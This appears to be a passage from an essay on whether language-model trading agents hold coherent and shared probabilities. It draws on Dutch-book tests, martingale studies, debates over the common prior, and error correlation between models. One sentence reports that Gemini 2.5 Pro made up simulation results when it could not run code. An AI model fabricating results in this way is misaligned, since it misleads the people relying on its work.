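*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether models' forecasts follow ten rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 per cent. The researchers asked each question separately and computed the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. A model failed a check if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50 per cent to an event and 60 per cent to its opposite. On questions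 from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58 per cent of the checks on opposites and 56 per cent of those on two wordings of the same question. Adjusting a forecaster's answers to satisfy one rule did not reliably improve their consistency with the other rules or their accuracy.

Andrews and Sarkar's test looks for the best set of bets across all the questions at once. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for event $i$, $b_i$ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if the event happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise, the guaranteed profit per dollar staked is

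$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i (M_{ij} - p_i).$$

This is also the most that any stated probability has to move to make them all coherent. A profit of 0.002 means that no probability has to move by more than 0.2 percentage points.

They asked 15 models about 14 events for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, with each question in a new session. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95 per cent of the questions, so random variation was not the main cause of its incoherence. But irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as a mention of a phone battery being at 70 per cent, made its answers less coherent.

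An agent can protect itself from Dutch books by refusing bets with small expected gains. If each of its probabilities is within one percentage point of a coherent set, requiring an expected gain of at least one cent per one-dollar contract is enough. On average across repeated runs, GPT-OSS-120B was that close for 94 of the 100 combinations. Mistral Small 3.2 would need a minimum expected gain of about 20 cents per contract on average, which would rule out most bets.

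Asking related questions together helps much more. When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 events in one prompt, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar effect with 30 sets of forecasting questions. When the questions were asked in separate chats, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single dialogue, the share fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. So an agent that prices each contract in a new session is easier to exploit than one that prices related contracts together. Developers may also be able to train for coherence, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes doing this with an adversary that searches for violations.

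### Predictable changes of mind

An agent's probabilities can be coherent at each moment and still change in a way that loses it money. A Bayesian agent's present probability equals the average of its possible posteriors, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. A sequence of beliefs with this property is a *martingale*. If the agent expects its probability to be 70 per cent tomorrow, it should be 70 per cent today. An agent at 60 per cent can expect to move to 80 or 40 with equal probability, because the average is still 60.

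Hellman and Pintér give an example of what can go wrong. An agent puts state 1 at 10 per cent and state 3 at 90, and rules out state 2. It will then learn whether the state is 3. If it isn't, the agent will put state 1 at 90 per cent and state 2 at 10. Suppose the agent holds a contract that costs it $1 in state 1 and pays it $9 in state 2 and nothing in state 3. Before learning anything, it expects to lose 10 cents and would pay 5 cents to get rid of the contract. Whatever it then learns, it will consider the contract exactly fair and take it back for nothing, so it loses 5 cents in every state.

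Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models, satisfy the martingale property. Under this property, a model's predictions should not drift on average as it generates more data, because its own guesses are not new evidence. In one experiment, they showed each model 50 results from a biased coin and had it generate more. Most models passed when they generated 25 more results, but failures were more common with 100. When the data were numbers from a bell curve instead of coin tosses, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

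Later tests used more ordinary questions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A martingale has to settle in this way, but settling doesn't prove that the model's probabilities form a martingale.

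*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) studied how models' beliefs change during reasoning. It used GPT-4o to rate how strongly a model believed something at each step, and measured how well the starting belief predicted the change. The relationship was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, so the models tended to become more convinced of what they already believed. Independent random errors in the ratings of starting beliefs would have made the relationship more negative. On forecasting questions the average score was 0.037, which means that if a model started 50 points higher on one question than on another, the gap grew by about two points with each step.

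Someone who knew about this could buy from the model on questions where its starting belief was high, sell to it where the belief was low, and reverse both trades after it had reasoned. They would profit on average, though not necessarily on any one pair of questions, and the profit would not depend on whether any of the events happened. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so the effect may differ in current ones.

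More capable models seem to update better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found this among models that had only been pretrained. Filbry and colleagues gave newer models an invented protein-classification problem that included prior probabilities and described how likely each experimental result was for each class. The models' posteriors were far from correct without step-by-step reasoning, but the best models were almost exactly right when they used it. On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it could not run code, but when it could, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal calculation.

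An agent that prices a contract on car shipments has no such description, so it has to supply its own prior and its own view of how likely each report would be. Filbry and colleagues came closer to this with Twenty Questions, comparing a model's beliefs with those implied by its own judgements about each answer. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. That is encouraging, although guessing an animal from yes-or-no answers is much simpler than reading a supplier's accounts.

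### States that a model has not considered

The no-trade theorem also assumes that the agents' priors cover the same set of possible states. Suppose model A's states include a strike at the car plant and model B's do not. B has no probability for a strike, which is different from a probability of zero, so A and B cannot have a common prior over A's states.

*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (Fritz and Lederman, 2016) distinguishes three ways an agent can be unaware of something: the agent may not be attending to it, may lack the concepts to think about it, or may be unable to process it. All three can happen with language models. GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when it saw all the events together, so its incoherence was probably due partly to inattention. A model may lack the concept of a product created after its training ended until someone describes the product to it. And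 Gemini 2.5 Pro could set up the harder protein problem but could not solve it without code.

Unawareness can make trade possible even with a common prior. In Fritz and Lederman's example, Alice and Bob both consider five states equally likely. We can restate the example as Bob offering to sell Alice a contract for $4.

| State | Contract pays | States Alice considers possible | Alice's estimate of its value |
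|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 1, 2, 3 | $4.33 |
| 2 | $5 | 2 | $5.00 |
| 3 | $7 | 3 | $7.00 |
| 4 | $5 | 4 | $5.00 |
| 5 | $1 | 3, 4, 5 | $4.33 |

Bob learns nothing and values the contract at $3.80, so he always wants to sell. Alice always wants to buy. Their willingness to trade is therefore common knowledge, and Alice loses 20 cents on average.

Her mistake is in states 1 and 5. In state 1, she considers states 2 and 3 possible, although she would have known the state in either of those. She could rule both out by noticing that she has not learned the state, and the contract would then be worth only $1 to her. Fritz and Lederman mention a Sherlock Holmes story in which a detective makes a similar mistake by overlooking that a dog did nothing in the night. An AI agent could do the same if it searched for news of a recall, found none, and did not count that as evidence.

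The no-trade theorem requires an agent's information to form a partition, and Alice's does not. With a partition, an agent that does not know something always knows that it does not know it. On a common definition, an agent that is unaware of something does not know it and does not know that it does not know it, so its information cannot form a partition. Fritz and Lederman doubt that this definition fits inattention, because people know many things that they are not attending to.

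An offer to bet can make the other party aware of a possibility it had not considered. If A offers B a contract on a strike at the plant, B learns that a strike is possible before it learns anything about how likely A thinks one is. B then has to choose a probability for an event that A may have been studying for weeks.

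## Whether rational agents ought to share a prior

If agent B has never considered a strike at the car plant, the laws of probability let it assign the strike any probability consistent with its others. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires more. If only one prior is rational, then when two models have the same information and still disagree, at least one has made a mistake, and they would do better to look for it than to bet. But if many priors are rational, both models may be right to bet.

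### Beliefs as information and beliefs as taste

The economist John Harsanyi held that rational people with the same information must have the same probabilities, because nothing else could give them a reason to differ. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, sets out Aumann's 1998 formal defence of this view. The defence assumes that we can always imagine agents with less information than they have, that agents with the same information have the same probabilities, and that agents update by Bayes' rule when they learn something. If two agents, A and B, had no private information, they would therefore have the same probabilities, π. If each then got its private information back, its probabilities would become π conditional on that information. Both posteriors come from π, so π is a common prior.

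Hédoin objects that "same information, same probabilities" just restates the common prior assumption, so the proof will persuade only people who already accept its conclusion. The rest of the argument is also weak for AI models, because a network without its training data assigns no probabilities to claims about car shipments, and training does not follow Bayes' rule.

The statistician Leonard Savage's theory supports the opposite view. It shows that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, the person acts as if maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. The axioms require consistency, but they do not favour one set of probabilities over another. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accepted that utilities are personal but not that probabilities are, when Savage's theory derives both for each person separately.

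The usual arguments for assuming a common prior are practical. Hellman reports one that if priors may differ, a theorist can explain any outcome by choosing priors that produce it. Hédoin, drawing on Morris, replies that theorists can choose convenient utilities just as freely. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* aims to show that models with different priors still rule out some outcomes. Milgrom and Stokey's theorem is an example, since it lets agents disagree about the hypotheses and still makes a definite prediction.

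Another answer is that we can always redescribe a difference in priors as a difference in utilities, because choices depend only on the product of the two. Suppose A and B are risk-neutral, and A gives an event E a probability of 0.5 while B gives it 0.3. B will make the same bets as an agent that shares A's 0.5 but values a dollar three sevenths as much if E happens as if it does not. So we cannot tell from betting odds alone whether two agents differ in their beliefs or in their tastes. Hanson rejects the redescription in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, because it would equally let us assume that priors differ, and because calling an event unlikely is not the same as caring little about what happens if it does occur. With a language model, we can also ask for its probabilities. If B states 30 per cent, a difference in belief is the simpler explanation.

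Harsanyi hoped that criteria such as simplicity would single out one rational prior. Hédoin thinks this might work for lotteries, but not for events that depend on what other people believe. If a contract pays according to tomorrow's market price, A's best estimate of that price depends on the priors of the agents who will be trading. If A doubts that they use Harsanyi's criteria, A should not rely on those criteria either.

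The view that every prior is rational has its own problem. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, point out that we can treat one person at two different times as two agents. If agents may have any priors, someone who gives a claim a probability of 70 per cent on Monday and 20 per cent on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between, has done nothing irrational. Most people would call that a mistake, so they have to limit how much priors can differ between closely related agents. But it is hard to say which agents the limit should cover. If Tuesday's self must share Monday's prior because the earlier self gave rise to the later one, the same reasoning would extend from parents to children, and eventually to all humans.

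AI models raise the same difficulty. When we call a model incoherent because the prices it gives in separate sessions are inconsistent with each other, we assume that the sessions ought to share a prior. Two assistants fine-tuned from one pretrained model also have a common origin, and it is not obvious why they should be exempt from the same requirement.

Gilboa (1992), in *Why the Empty Shells Were Not Fired*, describes an argument for a common prior that Aumann included in a 1985 working paper and then dropped. If we take away everything a person has learned, and then the information in their genes, what remains is an "empty shell" that can reason but does not know which person it will become. Nothing distinguishes one shell from another, so they must have the same prior. Aumann himself noticed that this doesn't follow, because two shells could be identical programs and still have different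 priors. If each program contains the line "I am smarter", shell *a* is certain that *a* is smarter than *b*, and shell *b* is certain of the opposite.

Copies of one model are the closest real example of such shells. If training has taught the model to trust its own analysis over anyone else's, two copies with identical parameters may each expect to win a bet against the other. Cowen and Hanson discuss a condition called *indexical independence* that would rule this out. Under this condition, John's opinion of his own reasoning may depend on his education and experience, but not on the mere fact that he is John.

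### Whether there was ever an earlier stage

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, questioned whether the common prior assumption has a clear meaning. If there was a time before the agents received their information, the prior is what they believed then, and a common prior is a claim about the past that need not be true. If there was no such time, the model only describes what the agents believe now, what they believe about each other's beliefs, and so on. The prior is then just a device for writing those beliefs down, and it makes little sense to ask whether the agents ought to share it.

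Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be imaginary, since arguments from axioms often depend on "hypothetical, artificial situations that never existed". In *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, Bonanno and Nehring (1996) instead define the assumption without an earlier stage. They say that agents have a common prior when they have no disagreement that is common knowledge.

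For AI models, the earlier stage is sometimes real. Two assistants fine-tuned from the same pretrained model both started as that model, and the developer may still have a saved copy to query. Two copies of one assistant share the stage just before they read their prompts. Models that different developers trained from scratch have no shared earlier stage, so a common prior between them could only be hypothetical.

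Even agents that share a prior may not reach agreement. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* points out that the usual motivation for assuming a common prior supports only the claim that rational agents update from the same prior, not that they know what it is. For example, two customers' trading agents could run on the same OpenAI model without either agent knowing it.

### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

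If you learned that the only reason you were convinced that fleas sing was that an experimenter had altered your brain, you would have good reason to drop the belief. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) applies the same reasoning to the ordinary causes of people's priors, such as genes and culture.

In the standard model, agents cannot reason about where their priors came from, because everyone's prior is the same in every state and is therefore common knowledge. Hanson enlarges the model to make this possible. A *pre-state* $(\omega, p)$ combines an ordinary state $\omega$ with a list $p = (p_1, \dots, p_n)$ of the priors that the agents receive. Each agent $i$ also has a *pre-prior* $q_i$, which gives a probability to every pre-state. It represents what the agent would have believed before it knew anything about the world or about who would get which prior. Different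 agents may have different pre-priors. The only requirement is a consistency condition, which Hanson calls *pre-rationality*:

$$q_i(E \mid p_1, \dots, p_n) = p_i(E) \quad \text{for every event } E.$$

In words, an agent's prior should equal what its pre-prior implies once it learns which priors everyone received.

The right-hand side contains only $p_i$, so an agent that knows its own prior must learn nothing more about E from the other agents' priors. It must also believe that it would have received a higher prior for E only in circumstances where E was more likely. Suppose the agent has prior $P$, another agent has prior $P'$, and the first agent thinks E would be just as likely if their priors were swapped. Under the condition, the probability of E is $P(E)$ in the actual case and $P'(E)$ in the swapped case, so the two priors must assign E the same probability.

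Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must believe that their own prior is connected to the size of the universe in a way that the other's is not. Ordinary genetic inheritance cannot explain such a connection, because it works the same way for both astronomers and does not depend on the size of the universe.

The argument is especially clear for two models that differ only in their random seeds and know it. Suppose A gives the car shipments a probability of 70 per cent and B gives them 50. The seeds had no connection with the carmaker, so A has to accept that swapping them between the two models would not change how likely the shipments are. But Hanson's condition would require A's pre-prior to give the shipments 70 per cent with the seeds as they are and 50 per cent with the seeds swapped. A must therefore either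 believe that its seed was special or give up its 70 per cent, and B is in the same position. Hanson allows a prior to depend on genetic attitudes that are average for the species, and the counterpart here would be the average over all runs of the training recipe.

Disagreement is easier to justify between models trained on different data, because the data can reflect what is happening at the carmaker. Suppose training can produce only a high prior of 70 per cent that the cars will ship or a low one of 30 per cent, and A's pre-prior puts the chance at 50 per cent. The pre-prior also assigns a probability of 0.7 to A's data producing the high prior if the cars are going to ship, and 0.3 if they are not. By Bayes' rule, learning that it has the high prior then raises A's probability of shipment from 50 to exactly 70 per cent, as the condition requires.

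But A must also believe that B's prior adds nothing. Suppose A instead thinks that B's data point the right way with probability 0.6, and that the two models' errors are independent. If A has the high prior and B has the low one, A's pre-prior gives

$$q_A(E \mid \text{A high, B low}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61.$$

So A should move to 61 per cent, even though it thinks its own data are better. If B agrees about whose data are better, it also moves to 61 per cent, and they have nothing left to bet on. If B instead thinks its own data are right with probability 0.7 and A's with probability 0.6, it moves only to 39 per cent. They still disagree about the shipments because they disagree about the origins of their priors. The title of Hanson's paper suggests that agents with different priors must disagree in this way.

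Developers select and filter data and test the results, so a model may have good reason to think that its training tracks the truth better than another's. We could check this by comparing the two models' forecasts on questions whose answers neither has seen. Without such a check, the claim deserves some suspicion. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and models that learn from human writing could pick up similar confidence.

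### Why an agent might reject the condition

In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Abram Demski (2018) discusses an objection from the computer engineer Wei Dai. A programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will give heads a probability of 2/3 or 1/3 on other coin flips. To satisfy Hanson's condition, the robot would have to believe that the programmer's coin predicted how other coins would land, and it has no reason to believe that.

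Yet the robot breaks no law of probability, and by its own prior, it would be worse off if it changed its probability of heads to 1/2. It would give up an expected gain of about 17 cents on every contract that costs 50 cents and pays a dollar for heads.

Demski shares Hanson's sense that something is wrong with the robot's beliefs but doubts that the condition gives the robot a reason to change them. The robot does not have a pre-prior. Hanson adds one to state the condition, so it is unclear why the robot should care about it. Demski also describes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that every chain of justification has to end somewhere, so an agent need not give up its prior just because a biased process produced it.

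Dai also complains that Hanson does not explain how an agent that fails the condition could come to satisfy it. The two models with different seeds have this problem, because under the condition they cannot keep both 70 and 50 per cent, but it does not determine which number they should adopt. Hanson answered that working out how to be rational from any starting point is too hard to do all at once, and that the paper only proposed one more constraint. Demski compared the condition to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Nash did not have to explain how players would reach an equilibrium before proposing the idea. But Demski added that if nobody can explain how an agent would become pre-rational, that will eventually count against the condition.

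Another of Demski's examples suggests a partial solution. In it, cosmic rays occasionally alter a robot's beliefs. Its designers cannot fully prevent this, but they can give the robot probabilities that lead it to repair itself when it finds evidence of the damage. Developers could similarly train a model to treat the effects of its random seed as noise and to give weight to the answers of models trained with other seeds.

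Developers have a reason to do so that the model itself may lack. As Demski notes in the discussion below the post, averaging opinions reduces the variance of the error without changing the bias. If ten runs make independent errors of the same typical size, averaging their opinions cuts the variance to a tenth. A developer isn't committed to any one run's prior and can use the average instead. Hanson's condition therefore seems a good standard for people who build agents, even if an agent that fails it has no reason of its own to change.

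### Testing for a common prior by asking questions

Whether or not rationality requires a common prior, we might hope to find out if two models have one by asking them what they believe. In *How common are common priors?*, Hellman and Samet (2012) study how restrictive the common-prior assumption is by fixing what each agent can learn, varying the agents' posteriors, and asking which combinations could have come from a common prior.

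Aumann's four-state example shows why the answer depends on the agents' information. A's cell {1, 2} and B's cell {1, 2, 3} both contain states 1 and 2, so both agents can end up comparing those states. A common prior fixes a single ratio between the probabilities of these states, so A's odds must match B's. If A considers the two equally likely and B considers state 1 even slightly more likely, they have no common prior.

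Now suppose B can also tell state 1 apart from {2, 3}. Then A compares 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and B compares only 2 with 3. Any odds the agents give will be consistent with a common prior, because no two of these odds concern the same pair of states.

Hellman and Samet call information like this *tight*, because giving either agent any more of it would also create new common knowledge. Suppose there are finitely many states and the meet has a single cell, as in Aumann's example. The information is then tight exactly when

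$$\text{total number of cells} = (\text{number of agents} - 1) \times \text{number of states} + 1.$$

For two agents and four states, tightness requires five cells in total. Aumann's example has four, and the altered version has five. When information is tight, every combination of posteriors has a common prior. When information is not tight, the combinations with a common prior are *nowhere dense*, meaning that any range of posteriors, however narrow, contains a smaller range in which no combination has a common prior. Tightness is unusual. For example, if A and B each see either a good report or a bad one, and all four combinations are possible, there are only four cells, so the information is not tight.

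A test could therefore mislead us in either direction. If the information is tight, a common prior will fit any answers the models give. If it is not tight, rounding the answers to whole percentages or random variation between one model's answers could be enough to rule out an exact common prior. Measuring how far the models are from a common prior, as Hellman's *prior distance* does, is more useful. The theorem also does not show that any particular pair is unlikely to share a prior, since training does not pick posteriors at random.

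Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion by allowing the information to vary. In his example, an asset is worth either $1 or $2. Its owner gives the low value a probability of 2/3, a buyer gives it 1/3, and neither has private information. The owner values the asset at about $1.33 and the buyer at about $1.67, so both want to trade at $1.50.

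Lipman then constructs a model with a common prior that matches the agents' beliefs, and their beliefs about each other's beliefs, up to any chosen level. Matching two levels requires four copies of the low state (L1 to L4) and four of the high state (H1 to H4), all equally likely.

| Owner's cell | Owner's probability of low value | Buyer's cell | Buyer's probability of low value |
|---|---|---|---|
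| {L1, L2, H1} | 2/3 | {L1, H1, H2} | 1/3 |
| {L3, L4, H2} | 2/3 | {L2, H3, H4} | 1/3 |
| {H3, H4} | 0 | {L3, L4} | 1 |

Suppose the true state is L1. The owner and buyer have the same probabilities as before, and each knows the other's. The difference appears only at the next level, because the owner thinks the state could be L2. In L2, the buyer would think it could be H3, where the owner would know that the asset was worth $2. Adding more copies matches more levels. Lipman proves that any finite number of levels can be matched this way if the agents' priors have the same *support*, meaning that neither rules out anything the other considers possible.

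We can ask a model what it believes, what it thinks another model believes, and what it thinks the other model believes about it, but we have to stop at some level. As long as the supports match, such answers can't prove that the models have different priors, because different private information could also explain them.

The two explanations can still lead to different behaviour. If the owner and buyer have different priors, they have no reason to call off the trade after thinking further. In the model with a common prior, the buyer would refuse in L2, because the owner's willingness to sell would rule out H3 and H4. The owner would refuse in H2, because the buyer's willingness to buy would rule out L3 and L4. In L1, both can therefore work out that they will trade only in L1 or H1. The asset is worth $1.50 on average in those two states, so neither expects to gain.

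Lipman's result concerns what agents believe in one actual state, but someone testing an AI model can restart it many times, give it a different document each time, and record all its posteriors. Differences in the documents then cannot explain a disagreement between models. Unless the models differ only in their seeds, differences in training data could still explain it, because retraining a large model on every dataset it might have had would cost far too much.

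## How alike the beliefs of separately trained models are, and what training does to them

Retraining large models is too expensive, but researchers can compare the answers of finished ones, or change one part of the training in much smaller models and keep the rest the same. Comparisons of finished models usually report an *error correlation*, which measures how strongly two models tend to be wrong on the same questions. This correlation is often high, but part of it comes from the questions themselves, and even a perfect correlation would not mean that the two models share a prior.

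### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* therefore looks only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, the rate was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

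The paper also estimates how much shared features and higher accuracy add to these rates. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had an estimated rate 13.5 points higher than two average models on Helm, and 5 points higher on Hugging Face. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

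On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Agreement this close may point to a common origin, though the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

The chance rates of 13 and 33 per cent are right only if all wrong answers are equally tempting, which they rarely are. People who do not know the capital of Australia are much more likely to say Sydney than Perth, so two of them can both say Sydney without having anything else in common. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards and allowed each answer option to have its own difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

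But Jo and colleagues could estimate difficulty only from the models' own answers. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, these seemed uncorrelated, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. As they added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any amount of agreement. They still think the Hugging Face models share some mistakes for reasons other than difficulty, because those models fell into two clusters that matched their developers better than their accuracy or the subjects they were good at.

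Removing difficulty may also remove the shared beliefs we want to measure. If every model says Sydney because the web mentions Sydney so often, the models share a belief and will not bet against each other on it. Subtracting that belief makes sense when asking whether two models are more alike than models in general, but it makes less sense when asking whether they have a common prior.

### Forecasts that share an outcome

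Forecasting is closer to what trading agents do. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that already had answers. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs. Some answers had probably been in the training data, but leaving out the 27 per cent of questions where this seemed likely barely changed the average correlation. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect one forecaster with some noise.

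That conclusion depends on how error is defined. Spiro defines it as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The same outcome is therefore subtracted from every model's forecast on a question, and this alone makes the errors correlate.

Suppose two forecasters know nothing. They draw their forecasts at random, independently of each other and of the events, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the events happen. The variance of the outcome $o$ is then 0.25 and that of each forecast $f$ is 0.04. The errors have only the outcome in common, so their correlation is

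$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(o)}{\operatorname{Var}(o) + \operatorname{Var}(f)} = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.04} \approx 0.86.$$

This is higher than any of the correlations between the three models. The example therefore shows that a correlation of 0.77 is no evidence that the models' forecasts were close. It doesn't show that the forecasts were unrelated, because the models were better than random. Spiro contrasts that average with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison is fair only if the human figures come from yes-or-no events and use the same definition of error.

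We can learn more from the differences between forecasts. Subtracting one model's error from another's cancels the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts. Spiro reports each model's average bias and its Brier score, which is the mean squared error of its forecasts. Together with the correlations, these imply a typical (root-mean-square) difference of about 25 percentage points between GPT-4o and Claude, and about 29 between Gemini and each of the others. Randomness in the answers should explain little of this, because Spiro set the sampling to be nearly deterministic. Two agents this far apart could easily find a price at which both wanted to trade. These are old models, though, and the prompt told them to reply with only a number. Newer models that reason before answering may be closer together.

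A better test would measure the correlation between forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not. The two random forecasters would then have a correlation of zero.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* has the same problem. It had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and defined each model's error as its rating minus a human's. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. But if the human rater misjudged a CV, that mistake became part of every model's error.

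Estimates of fixed quantities give stronger evidence that models make similar errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They measured each error in powers of ten. Across questions, errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between two answers from different models.

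Here the true value could have the same effect as the shared outcome, because all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover typically at about two million. But after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, two models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69, so the models tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions. Similar training text or the way the questions were written could explain this. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, but suspected mistakes were too rare to explain most of it.

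Similar priors would produce this pull towards a middle value, because a Bayesian agent with weak evidence keeps its estimate close to what it considered typical beforehand. On 15 questions about objects in containers, the crossover fell to about 800, as we would expect if the models had a different idea of what is typical for that kind of question. The figure is imprecise because there were so few questions.

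### What error correlation leaves out

Agents with a common prior need not have correlated errors. Suppose two copies of one model estimate how often a supplier delivers on time, each from records of a different 1,000 deliveries. The copies have the same prior, but with this much data their estimates depend almost entirely on the records, so knowing one copy's error would hardly help predict the other's.

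Correlated errors do not guarantee a common prior either. If A's probability is exactly ten points higher than B's on every question, A's error is always B's error plus 0.1, and the correlation is 1. Yet with no private information, A and B would bet against each other on every question.

Agents can also make the same errors because they have read the same documents. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) varied how much evidence a group of forecasting agents shared. The group did about equally well whether the agents shared 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the evidence, and much worse when every agent had all of it. Agents with identical documents may have very different priors, but if the documents are persuasive enough, the difference may not show in their forecasts.

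The no-trade theorem requires concordant beliefs, meaning that the models agree on how to interpret new evidence. We can't infer this from the models' past errors, because two models could miss the same quiz questions and still disagree about whether a supplier's optimistic report means anything. To test for concordance, we would have to show both models the same reports and compare how much their odds changed.

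### What the random seed changes

In the PolyPythia runs, van der Wal and colleagues found that agreement between small models trained from different seeds peaked at about 0.7 (1 is perfect agreement) after 1,000 training steps. By step 10,000 it had fallen to about 0.5, where it stayed until training ended at step 143,000. Two of the ten runs at the largest size also had sudden jumps in training error and ended with unusual accuracy, so a seed can occasionally matter a good deal.

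Agreement on multiple-choice answers is a coarse measure. Fehlauer and colleagues compared the full probabilities that different runs assigned to the next word, using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

This is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as $q$ gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under $p$. It detects differences that a correlation would miss. If two models rank all words in the same order but one puts more of its probability on the top-ranked words, their scores for individual words can correlate almost perfectly even though their probabilities differ.

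At the start of training, all runs give every word nearly the same probability. They become more alike while they learn how common each word is. From about step 256 to step 2,000, when they begin to use context, they become less alike, and afterwards the larger models slowly become more similar. Their predictions improve the whole time. Models can become more accurate and less alike at the same time because they start with nearly the same predictions, which then improve in different ways.

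By the end of training, the runs agreed closely on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of". They were further apart on rare words than before training began, and they also agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on grammatical words. The name of a parts supplier is a rare word, so the seed may matter most for the kind of detail that agents would bet on. These were all small models, and much larger ones may differ less.

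Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) measured many kinds of difference between language models on one scale, using the probabilities the models assigned to the same 10,000 texts (*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*).

| Models compared | KL divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Same recipe, different random seeds (410 million parameters) | about 0.1 |
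| Same family, different sizes | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) |
| Before and after rounding the parameters to 8 bits | 0.44 (median) |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 (median) |
| Random pairs across all model types | 2.2 (median) |

A byte is about one character of English, and one bit is a factor of two in probability. So at 0.1 bits per byte, one run assigns a typical ten-character stretch of its own text about twice the probability that another run does. The figure for seeds excludes the two unusual runs.

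The order of the table mostly matches the degrees of separation we started with, except for rounding. Providers round a model's parameters to save memory, and Kishino and colleagues found that this changes its predictions about as much as fine-tuning does. Two agents that appear to be copies of one model may therefore differ if only one of their providers has rounded the parameters. The scale measures how models predict text, including its spelling and layout, so a large distance need not mean a large disagreement about car shipments.

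### Shared data and similar representations

Many people suspect that models from different developers resemble each other because they learn from the same web. This is plausible but hard to test on commercial models, because their developers seldom publish their training data. Spiro offers some indirect evidence. Forecasts that Metaculus users made before the release of ChatGPT had errors that varied by topic in much the same way as the three models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology questions, both groups overestimated the frequency of events by 25 percentage points. Spiro infers that the models picked up human biases from their training text.

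The shared outcome is a problem here too. If, by chance, few of the technology events in the sample happened, both the users and the models would appear to have overestimated how likely they were. With only 16 technology questions from that period, chance could have had a considerable effect.

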